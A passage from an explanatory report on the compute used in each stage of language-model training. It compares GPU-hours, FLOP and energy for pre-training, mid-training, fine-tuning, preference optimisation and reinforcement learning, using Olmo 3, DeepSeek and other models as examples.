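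- **GPU-hours.** The developers' figures for days and GPUs multiply out to about 977,000 GPU-hours, 7% fewer than Morrison and colleagues list. Using the lower number would add about two percentage points.

A utilisation of about 30% is therefore a fair estimate. Utilisation was similar for Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus-70B. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the utilisation comes to about 29%.

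At its final speed, the Olmo 3 run would have taken about 779,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter less than it actually took. The developers mention crashes and other engineering problems. They also sped up the software during some of their runs, so the early part of this one may have been slower. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

### Mid-training and long-context extension

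Olmo 3's final runs for mid-training and long-context extension were much smaller than its pre-training runs:

| Stage | 7B: tokens | 7B: H100-hours | 32B: tokens | 32B: H100-hours | 32B: hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion | 234,475 | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 | 191 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | 4,848 | 2 × 100 billion | 29,058 | 145 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 4,781 | 100 billion | 23,497 | 235 |

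For the larger model, the two later stages together took 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. The team ran mid-training twice in parallel on different data and merged the resulting models. Morrison and colleagues report 50 billion tokens for the larger model's long-context stage, but the table uses the figure of 100 billion from the developers' own report.

Long-context extension took about 60% more GPU-hours per token than mid-training because attention takes more compute per token when texts are longer. The model processed texts of 65,536 tokens in this stage, up from 8,192 in pre-training and mid-training, and the software had to divide each text among eight GPUs. The same effect occurs in smaller models. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), pre-training a 259-million-parameter model took 28 GPU-hours with texts of 512 tokens and 83 GPU-hours with texts of about 32,000.

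Inefficient software can also make a short training stage use a lot of compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 6,300 GPU-hours to pre-train a three-billion-parameter model and another 1,900 to mid-train it. Much of the mid-training compute was used to process padding, the blank tokens added to make texts the same length.

Teams run many trials of mid-training and long-context extension, partly because each one uses little compute. One full pre-training run of the larger Olmo 3 model takes as many GPU-hours as 72 of its mid-training runs, or more than 200 of the smaller model's. All these trials can start from the same checkpoint, so the team has to pre-train only once. The trials also use a nearly finished model, which avoids many of the problems of small proxies.

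Mid-training also requires a lot of testing because its mixture combines many kinds of data. The Olmo developers tested individual data sources in small, quick experiments, then tried complete mixtures to see how good the base model was and how well it responded to post-training. Morrison and colleagues report that development took 97.5% of the GPU-hours for mid-training and data mixing.

A team has to run the long-context stage to find out whether it works, because earlier results are a poor guide. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) pre-trained models with slightly different architectures on 140 billion tokens each, then trained them on 10 billion tokens of long texts. Scores before this extension largely failed to predict scores after it, even on a shorter version of the same benchmark. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tried two extension methods on a seven-billion-parameter model with a different architecture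 before choosing one for the release.

### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. The *compute-optimal* choice is the one that gives the lowest loss. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known for its Chinchilla model, found that this was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Cracks in the Foundation* still uses that study for its figure of 140 billion tokens.

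Many developers deliberately train small models for much longer, a practice called *overtraining*. *Search From the Start* (2026) calls a 400-million-parameter model overtrained at about 250 tokens per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on about 850. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *It's All Training* (2026) puts the Llama model's training compute at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 94 times as much as 20 tokens per parameter would have required.

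The extra training can be worthwhile because a smaller model uses less compute per generated token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used to train Olmo 3's larger model could have trained a model with 94 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens. That model would probably have reached a lower loss, but because generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, it would need almost three times as much compute per token as the Olmo model. After generating about 8.5 trillion tokens, the Olmo model would have saved as much compute as its entire training run used. A model that serves millions of people can generate that many tokens, but a research model may never do so.

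A better architecture can reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than the smaller Olmo 3 model to reach the same loss on web text, and it trained at about the same speed. If that reduction held for a whole run, it would save about 82,000 H100-hours.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Developers have been reducing the share of parameters that mixture-of-experts models use for each token. Mixtral, from 2023, uses 28%. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, uses 5.5%, and the largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses 3.1%, or 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek trained that model on 33 trillion tokens, using about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A *dense* model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have needed 33 times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens.

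The saving in GPU-hours is smaller, however. Tao and colleagues compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of equal quality:

ratio of GPU-hours = (FLOP of mixture ÷ FLOP of dense model) × (speed of dense model ÷ speed of mixture)

Speed here means useful FLOP per GPU-hour. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts model needs half as many FLOP as a dense model. It finishes training only 1.08 times as fast as the dense model with inefficient software, and 1.67 times as fast with good software.

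Speed drops because the GPUs have to store and update all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. They also have to send each token to the right experts, and some experts receive more tokens than others. When Tao and colleagues added experts to a small test model, the compute per token hardly changed, but their old software slowed down, while the new software kept most of its speed.

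### Lower-precision arithmetic

GPUs calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Using fewer bits therefore reduces the GPU-hours a training run takes, but not its FLOP.

Numbers with very few bits can be too imprecise for training. Tao and colleagues use a format in which small blocks of 8-bit numbers share a scaling factor. This speeds up the large matrix multiplications and reduces how much data the GPUs store and exchange. They still keep the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because rounding would otherwise erase many small updates.

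Utilisation figures for such runs depend on which peak speed they are measured against. Tao and colleagues use the GPUs' 16-bit peak, even when the GPUs calculate in 8 bits, so that they can compare all their runs on one scale. Using the 8-bit peak instead would halve a run's utilisation figure.

### GPU-hours by stage in other models

DeepSeek-V3 was an early example of a large model with published GPU-hours for each stage. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between GPUs. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report divides this total into three stages.

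Two reports from 2026 give similar breakdowns. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian mixture-of-experts model with three billion active parameters, trained from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens. The newer report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), describes a model whose developers continued the pre-training of an existing one.

| Model | Report | GPU | Pre-training | Mid-training | Long-context extension | Post-training |
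|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2,664,000 | not listed | 119,000 | 5,000 |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | A100 | 235,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Indic-first model | October 2026 | H200 | 25,300 (continued) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 |

The mid-training figure for the Indic-first model is for what its developers call annealing, a closing phase of continued pre-training.

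DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is its total GPU-hours priced at $2 each. It covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and ablations. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that utilisation was about 35% of the GPUs' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, though, and utilisation was 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 needed 3.1 times as many FLOP for pre-training as the larger Olmo 3 model, but only 2.5 times as many GPU-hours.

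EngGPT2's later stages used GPUs less efficiently than pre-training. Utilisation was about 21% in pre-training, 14% in the long-context stage and 8% in mid-training. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low mid-training figure to extra data processing and to masking, which excludes some tokens from the calculation. Mid-training therefore took 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training but only 2% as many FLOP.

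Post-training took about a third of the listed GPU-hours for the Indic-first model, compared with 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3. One reason is that the Indic-first model's developers spent more than three times as many GPU-hours on post-training as DeepSeek did. Another is that they started from a model that was already pre-trained, and their table excludes the compute used for that earlier work. It also excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations.

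## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

A newly pre-trained model can continue a text, but it often fails to answer a question properly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name but went on to governors, senators and fragments of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same model, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

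Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference optimisation. Both usually train on a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during the run. They therefore use much less compute than most large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers as it trains.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Each training example consists of a prompt and an answer for the model to imitate. The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that it covers only the answer:

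loss = −(1/A) × Σ ln p(answer token | the prompt and the answer so far)

The sum runs over the A tokens of the answer. It leaves out the prompt, which developers call *masking*, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. Masking saves almost no compute, because the GPUs still process the prompt. With a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 800, the loss covers 800 tokens, but training takes about 6 × parameters × 1,000 FLOP.

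Fine-tuning uses smaller batches than pre-training. According to Lambert, OLMo 2 7B processed 1,024 texts per step in pre-training and 256 in post-training. A smaller batch occupies fewer GPUs, so a team can run several fine-tuning jobs at the same time on a cluster that one pre-training run would fill.

### Direct preference optimisation

In preference optimisation, the model also learns what to avoid. Each example has a prompt, a better answer (*chosen*) and a worse answer (*rejected*). In the older method, developers trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores while keeping it close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO).

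They started from the solution to the older problem. If a model has learned a reward perfectly, the reward for an answer must equal

reward = β × ln(p(answer) ÷ p_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, and p_ref is the probability from the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. In the standard theory of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. This leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

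loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen) ÷ p_ref(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) ÷ p_ref(rejected))])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

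Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the parameters. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### Counting the passes

To calculate the DPO loss, the model in training and the frozen reference model each have to process both answers. *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a preference method without a reference model, counts this as four forward passes. Only the model in training needs backward passes, one for each answer. In the table, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in a prompt with one answer.

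| Method | Forward passes, trained model | Backward passes, trained model | Forward passes, reference model | FLOP per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6NT |
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16NT |
| ORPO | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12NT |

A DPO pair therefore takes about 2.7 times as much compute as a fine-tuning example of the same length. ORPO halves the number of forward passes but saves only a quarter of the compute, because it needs as many backward passes as DPO.

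The reference model never changes, so its probabilities can be calculated once and stored. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes doing this to save memory when training a model with 70 billion parameters, since a frozen copy takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing the probabilities doesn't reduce the arithmetic in a single pass over the data, but a team that tries four learning rates on the same pairs can reuse them, which lowers the total from 64NT to 52NT per pair.

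*What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) tests a supervised fine-tuning method in which a frozen reference model scores every example before training. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 30,000 examples, scoring took 0.48 hours and training took 1.58. Scoring therefore added only 30% to the training time, close to the third that the operation count predicts for a single pass over the data.

### Olmo 3's final runs

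Morrison and colleagues list the GPU-hours and energy used for each of Olmo 3's final runs. The energy figures include energy used by the rest of the data centre.

| Final run | 7B: GPU-hours | 32B: GPU-hours | 32B: energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking fine-tuning, first run | 2,409 | 9,015 | 12,417 |
| Thinking fine-tuning, second run | none | 9,055 | 12,447 |
| Instruct: supervised fine-tuning | 167 | 647 | 875 |
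| Instruct: DPO | 225 | 775 | 441 |
| Think: DPO | 286 | 661 | 499 |

The thinking runs, which use example answers with long written reasoning, are part of the base that both variants share. Morrison and colleagues explain that this stage also improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

The Instruct model's own fine-tuning and DPO took 1,422 GPU-hours, equal to 0.14% of the pre-training total. The two thinking runs took 1.7%, mostly because the thinking dataset contains more text. It has 22.1 billion tokens, or about 9,800 per example, while the Instruct dataset has 1.7 billion.

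Fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as pre-training. The Olmo team trained on the thinking data twice. If the published token counts cover one pass, each thinking run took about 204 GPU-hours per billion tokens processed. The Instruct run took 190, assuming it also made two passes, and pre-training took 191. Efficient software matters as much in fine-tuning as in pre-training. According to *Olmo 3*, moving supervised fine-tuning to the team's pre-training software made it eight times as fast.

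For the Instruct model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) took more GPU-hours than supervised fine-tuning but used only half as much energy. The GPUs drew about 270 watts on average during DPO and about 650 during fine-tuning, so they were probably idle for much of the DPO run. This may be partly because the pre-training software did not yet support DPO.

Further fine-tuning the Olmo Think model on answers from Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. DPO instead paired those answers with much weaker ones from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so that Olmo could learn from the contrast. Training on 200,000 such pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66 to 71 and on a programming benchmark from 76 to 82, but its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 84 to 81. The DPO stage took less than 4% as many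 GPU-hours as the two thinking runs.

### Why the recipe takes more compute than the run

A *recipe* is the set of choices behind a model's post-training, including the data, the order of the stages and the settings. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few training runs. The Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about seven billion parameters. That count includes evaluations, so there were fewer training runs.

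The estimate is a rule of thumb, but Olmo 3's records are consistent with it. In supervised fine-tuning, development took about 13 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, and in DPO it took 34 times as many.

Some of this compute goes to choosing the data. To build the thinking dataset, the Olmo team trained one model on a base mix of 100,000 examples and others on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples from a single source. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0, so the team had to run a range of tests on every mix. It kept each trial to less than a tenth of the full dataset. For DPO, it saved compute by comparing mixes with short answers, then generating long reasoning only for the three best.

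Good settings don't always carry over from one base model to another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 models needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe for Llama 3.1. The developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model at five learning rates, then repeated the best run with a different random seed, which changes chance elements such as the order of the data. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates for a new base model, then a narrower sweep and several seeds. At 647 GPU-hours each, ten runs of Olmo 3's Instruct fine-tuning would take 6,470 GPU-hours before any of the later steps.

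Even with a finished recipe, a team needs compute for more than the final runs. For the 32-billion-parameter thinking model, the Olmo team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The sweep took about 36,900 GPU-hours, half of which went to the two runs that the team merged. The team spent another 12 hours evaluating, merging and checking the results.

Evaluation uses more compute in post-training than in pre-training because reasoning models write long answers. It took 10 to 20% of the compute the Olmo team used to develop its recipe on the smaller model. For each AIME problem, the model wrote 32 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each.

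The repetition is necessary because scores vary by chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the scores from repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead for one learning rate over another could easily be luck. Averaging ten attempts on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench reduced the standard deviation to 0.3 points but required generating ten times as many answers.

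In a small project, evaluation can take nearly as much compute as training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) fine-tuned models that fill in missing code, to stop them inventing things that don't exist. The project's log has 554 jobs, including 427 completed evaluations, 31 supervised fine-tuning runs and 4 preference-optimisation runs. The rest failed, or the researchers cancelled or replaced them. Training took about 640 H100-hours and evaluation about 500.

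### Synthetic data as hidden compute

These figures exclude the cost of producing the answers that the models learn from. In 2023, Meta used 1.4 million preference pairs to train Llama 2. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* gives a rough guess of $10 million to $20 million for the model's post-training, based mainly on staff and data costs. Developers now often generate answers with other models, which moves much of the expense from people to GPUs.

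For example, to collect solutions to Python problems, the Olmo team had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write up to 16 answers to each prompt. It kept the answers that passed a set of automatic tests. The discarded answers use compute too:

generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's parameters × tokens per answer × number of answers

Suppose a generator with 32 billion parameters writes four answers for every one the team keeps. Generation then takes about 256 billion FLOP per token of training data. Training a model of the same size on that token twice takes 384 billion FLOP. Training a student with seven billion parameters the same way takes only 84 billion, so generating the data takes about three times as much compute as training on it. The ratio of generation to training is often higher in GPU-hours, because generation usually uses a GPU's arithmetic capacity less efficiently.

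Generating data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the AMD MI250X accelerators of Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues count these hours separately from the 8.3 million H100-hours used for training and development. They count the two processors in each MI250X as separate GPUs. Each processor draws about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100 doing similar work.

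Data generation and training can be roughly compared by their energy use. Morrison and colleagues attribute 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide to data generation and 647 tonnes to all the final training runs combined, including pre-training. They use the same overheads and carbon intensity for both, so generating the data used about 4% more energy than the final runs. Some of the generation was for reinforcement learning, where the team used generated answers to filter out prompts that were too easy.

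Even this figure is incomplete. About a third of the thinking examples use mathematics prompts from OpenThoughts3, an existing public dataset, and the team reused the dataset's reasoning wherever it was complete. The figure excludes the compute that an earlier project used to generate that reasoning. It also excludes the compute that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used to write tests for the Python solutions.

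Other developers disclose different parts of the cost:

| Project | Data generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5,000 GPU-hours for the fine-tuning datasets | about 41,000 H800-hours |
| *It's All Training* | 10,804 H100-hours | 5,131 H100-hours |
| *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* | about 2.5 million requests | about 640 H100-hours |
| Indic-first model | not included | 17,205 H200-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning |

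The figures for DeepSeek's reasoning model come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and leave out R1-Zero, a related model that took another 101,000 GPU-hours to train. In *It's All Training*, generating text took two thirds of the GPU-hours, but most of that text was for pre-training. The developers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose compute they could not count. They divide the compute used to produce the final corpus among the four models they trained on it, so each model's share would fall if they trained a fifth model.

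The requests in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* had about 4,000 input tokens each, or 10 billion in total. A smaller version of the recipe, with two generators and 50,000 examples, scored almost as well at about half the total cost. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves out the compute for translating text. Even without it, the paper reports that supervised fine-tuning took more than 22 times as many GPU-hours as the released reinforcement-learning run, so supervised fine-tuning does not always use less compute than reinforcement learning.

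Newer recipes make it harder to separate data generation from training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from the 2024 sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to recipes with many specialist models. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, one model writes answers and learns from how several specialists would have continued them. The specialists' parameters aren't in the released model, so their training counts as development compute, even though the recipe requires it.

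## Reinforcement learning and the cost of generating answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, called *rollouts*, throughout the run, and training makes the better ones more likely. A rollout can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and GPUs usually do far less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train on it. This stage can therefore take many GPU-hours but relatively few FLOP.

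### One training step

Many current recipes build on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In the version described in *Olmo 3*, a step works as follows:

1. The software samples a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks.
2. One set of GPUs, the *generators*, writes several rollouts for each prompt, one token at a time.
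3. A *verifier* scores each rollout. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. For open-ended chat, the Olmo team had another language model, Qwen3 32B, judge the answers.
4. The software subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The difference is the rollout's *advantage*.
5. Another set of GPUs, the *trainers*, runs forward and backward passes on the rollouts and updates the parameters. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.
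6. The trainers send the new parameters to the generators.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, and each correct answer scores 1. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The Olmo team discarded such groups and generated others until the batch was full, but generating the discarded groups had already used compute.

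Differences in length cause further waste. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens in one setting where the limit was about 32,000. Having each generator wait for the longest rollout in its batch would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute. The team instead started a new rollout as soon as another finished. It also updated the generators without pausing them, so the model could change partway through an answer. This made the system up to four times as fast on the same hardware, without hurting accuracy. With these and other improvements, the team repeated a 15-day run of the smaller Think model in six days, with similar performance.

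Waiting is a bigger problem when the model works as an agent, because a rollout can include web searches, program runs and other slow steps. Reflection AI reports that the median rollout for Beam took about 12 minutes, but about 2% of rollouts took more than an hour. In roughly one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. The company set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it.

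### Counting the operations

Because the generators process tokens that the trainers never use, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two kinds of work separately, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in generation and 6 for each token in training. With a term for additional scoring passes, the formula is:

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ N × (2G + 2S + 6T)

N is the number of parameters, or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. G is the number of tokens processed in generation, including those in discarded rollouts, and T is the number of tokens trained on. S is the number of tokens processed in extra forward passes, which some recipes use to compare the model with a frozen reference copy.

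If the trainers use every generated token and there are no extra passes, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A reference model of the same size raises it to 10, as in the calculation at the start. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also gives 10 without a reference model, because it includes an extra pass to recalculate the probability of each generated token before the update.

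The same paper counts the compute for on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores the student's answers. The teacher adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter for each token. With a student of 7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, the total rises from 70 billion to 134 billion FLOP per token. A language model that judges answers also adds compute, in proportion to its size and the amount of text it reads and writes.

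Discarded rollouts add less compute than their number might suggest, because they need no training pass. If the software discards half of the generated tokens, the total rises from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter for each token it keeps. The ratio of generation to training can be much higher for agents. In an experiment with an 8.19-billion-parameter agent model, *Divergent Paths* (2026) attributes 89% of the FLOP to generation. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in generation and 6 in training, the generators processed about 24 tokens for each one the trainers used. The generation count includes text the agent reads as well as text it writes, and the trainers skipped groups with identical scores.

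### Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3

The table compares the final reinforcement-learning runs for the 32-billion-parameter versions of Think, the reasoning model, and Instruct, the instruction-following model. The figures are from Morrison and colleagues.

| | Think | Instruct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on | 18.7 billion | 564 million | 33 |
| Trainer GPU-hours | 27,400 | 2,853 | 10 |
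| Generator GPU-hours | 68,500 | 2,853 | 24 |
| Data-centre energy (kWh) | 97,965 | 4,343 | 23 |

Think used 17 times as much energy as Instruct, including the other post-training steps that the two models do not share. Morrison and colleagues attribute the gap to longer answers and more training steps. The reasoning models' rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768.

For Think, 20 machines with eight GPUs each generated answers while another eight machines trained the model on them. At that size, the run's GPU-hours correspond to about 18 days. The training machines were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. In one run that the developers call broadly representative, training took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in a step. The generating machines drew around 600 watts per GPU and the training machines between 130 and 220, so generation accounted for 87% of Think's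 separate post-training energy.

In return, reinforcement learning improved on direct preference optimisation by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

Across all the Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning took about 1.41 million GPU-hours, of which only 115,000 went to final runs, a development multiplier of about 12. Even with that much compute, the team could not test every option. It tried individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested most changes to the algorithm on mathematics only, and reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one.

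### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different answers

The trainers and generators for the larger Think model took 95,900 GPU-hours in total. Compared with pre-training, that is:

95,900 ÷ 1,050,287 ≈ 9.1%

To compare the FLOP, assume that the generators produced exactly as many tokens as the trainers used, and ignore attention. The formula then gives 8 FLOP per parameter per token:

reinforcement learning ≈ 8 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

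The earlier calculation, which assumed 6 trillion tokens, put pre-training at about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning used about 0.42% as much compute as pre-training. With the 5.5 trillion tokens that the run actually covered, the figure is 0.45%. Reinforcement learning used 6.9% as much energy as pre-training.

The gap between 9% and 0.4% comes from differences in utilisation. On these assumptions, the GPUs used about 1.4% of their peak arithmetic rate in reinforcement learning, compared with 31% in pre-training. The trainers reached about 3.7%, partly because they spent so much time idle. The developers also gave them the minimum number of GPUs that could hold the model in memory and did not try to make them fast.

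The generators reached only about 0.5%. In pre-training, a GPU can use each parameter it loads from memory for thousands of tokens at once, because the whole text already exists. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to load the parameters again for each new token in a rollout. Generating many rollouts together helps, but the GPU still spends much of its time moving data. It draws almost as much power as in pre-training, so the energy share is much closer to the GPU-hour share than to the FLOP share.

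The assumptions make the FLOP figure too low, but not by enough to close the gap. Some rollouts went unused, so the generators must have produced more than 18.7 billion tokens. The share would be 0.6% if they produced three times as many, and 1.4% if they produced ten times as many. Attention uses more compute in long answers, but even doubling the original estimate for reinforcement learning would leave its share below 1%. The calculation also omits the judge model and any extra scoring passes.

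The better unit depends on the purpose. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses FLOP to study how to divide compute between stages, because running time also depends on hardware and software, which differ between stages. A team reserving a cluster needs to know the GPU-hours. Compute thresholds in laws are generally set in operations, and by that measure this run adds very little.

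### Growth at leading developers

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly from a small base. Until reasoning models appeared around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. It also notes that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

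Epoch AI argues that this change explains why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. If the new reasoning methods let a developer match its performance with a tenth of the pre-training, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would be enough. OpenAI could have spent the savings on more post-training, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time while competitors were releasing strong models. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

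The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark. The argument also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) similarly report, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. If so, OpenAI pre-trained once and then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. Comparing pre-training and post-training compute for a single model in the series would not show this, because each model's total would include the same pre-training compute.

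xAI made a stronger claim about its own model in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said this took ten times as much compute as reinforcement learning for Grok 3. The announcement gives no GPU-hours or FLOP for either stage, so it does not establish that the two were equal. A run can occupy a cluster large enough for pre-training but finish much sooner.

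Other developers were still using much less compute for post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pre-training, and that the figure for Qwen's developers was around 5%. DeepSeek reported a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025.

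Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reported one of the highest shares of compute used after pre-training the base model. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the company as saying that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pre-training the base model. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta) reports that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% went into pre-training the base model, Cursor's part was almost six times as large. The 85% may include continued pre-training on code, which Cursor used for Composer 2, so it does not show how much compute went into reinforcement learning alone.

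Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam allows a rough comparison between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, or at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning for the model's agent skills took about four weeks on as many as 10,500 of these GPUs, or up to 7.1 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning therefore used more GPU-hours than pre-training if it ran on more than about 59% of those 10,500 GPUs on average.

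Comparing FLOP could give a different result. Beam's reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 100 million rollouts would use as much compute as pre-training only if they averaged almost 180,000 tokens, about 12 times the Olmo 3 average given above. Text that an agent reads during a task would count towards this length, so such an average is possible but far from certain.

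| Model | Stage covered | Compute relative to pre-training | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | post-training | under 5%, estimated | not specified |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | reinforcement learning | 9% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | post-training | over 10% | cost |
| Composer 1.5 | post-training | over 100% | not specified |
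| Beam | reinforcement learning | probably over 100% | GPU-hours |

A compute figure for Beam's final training run might leave this stage out. Reflection AI trained one expert model for agent tasks and another for alignment, then combined their abilities through distillation. As with the specialist models described earlier, the agent expert's training counts as development compute unless the distillation started from that expert's parameters.

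### ScaleRL and the returns to more compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what a developer gains from a longer reinforcement learning run. They mainly trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, and set aside 1,000 problems to measure its progress.

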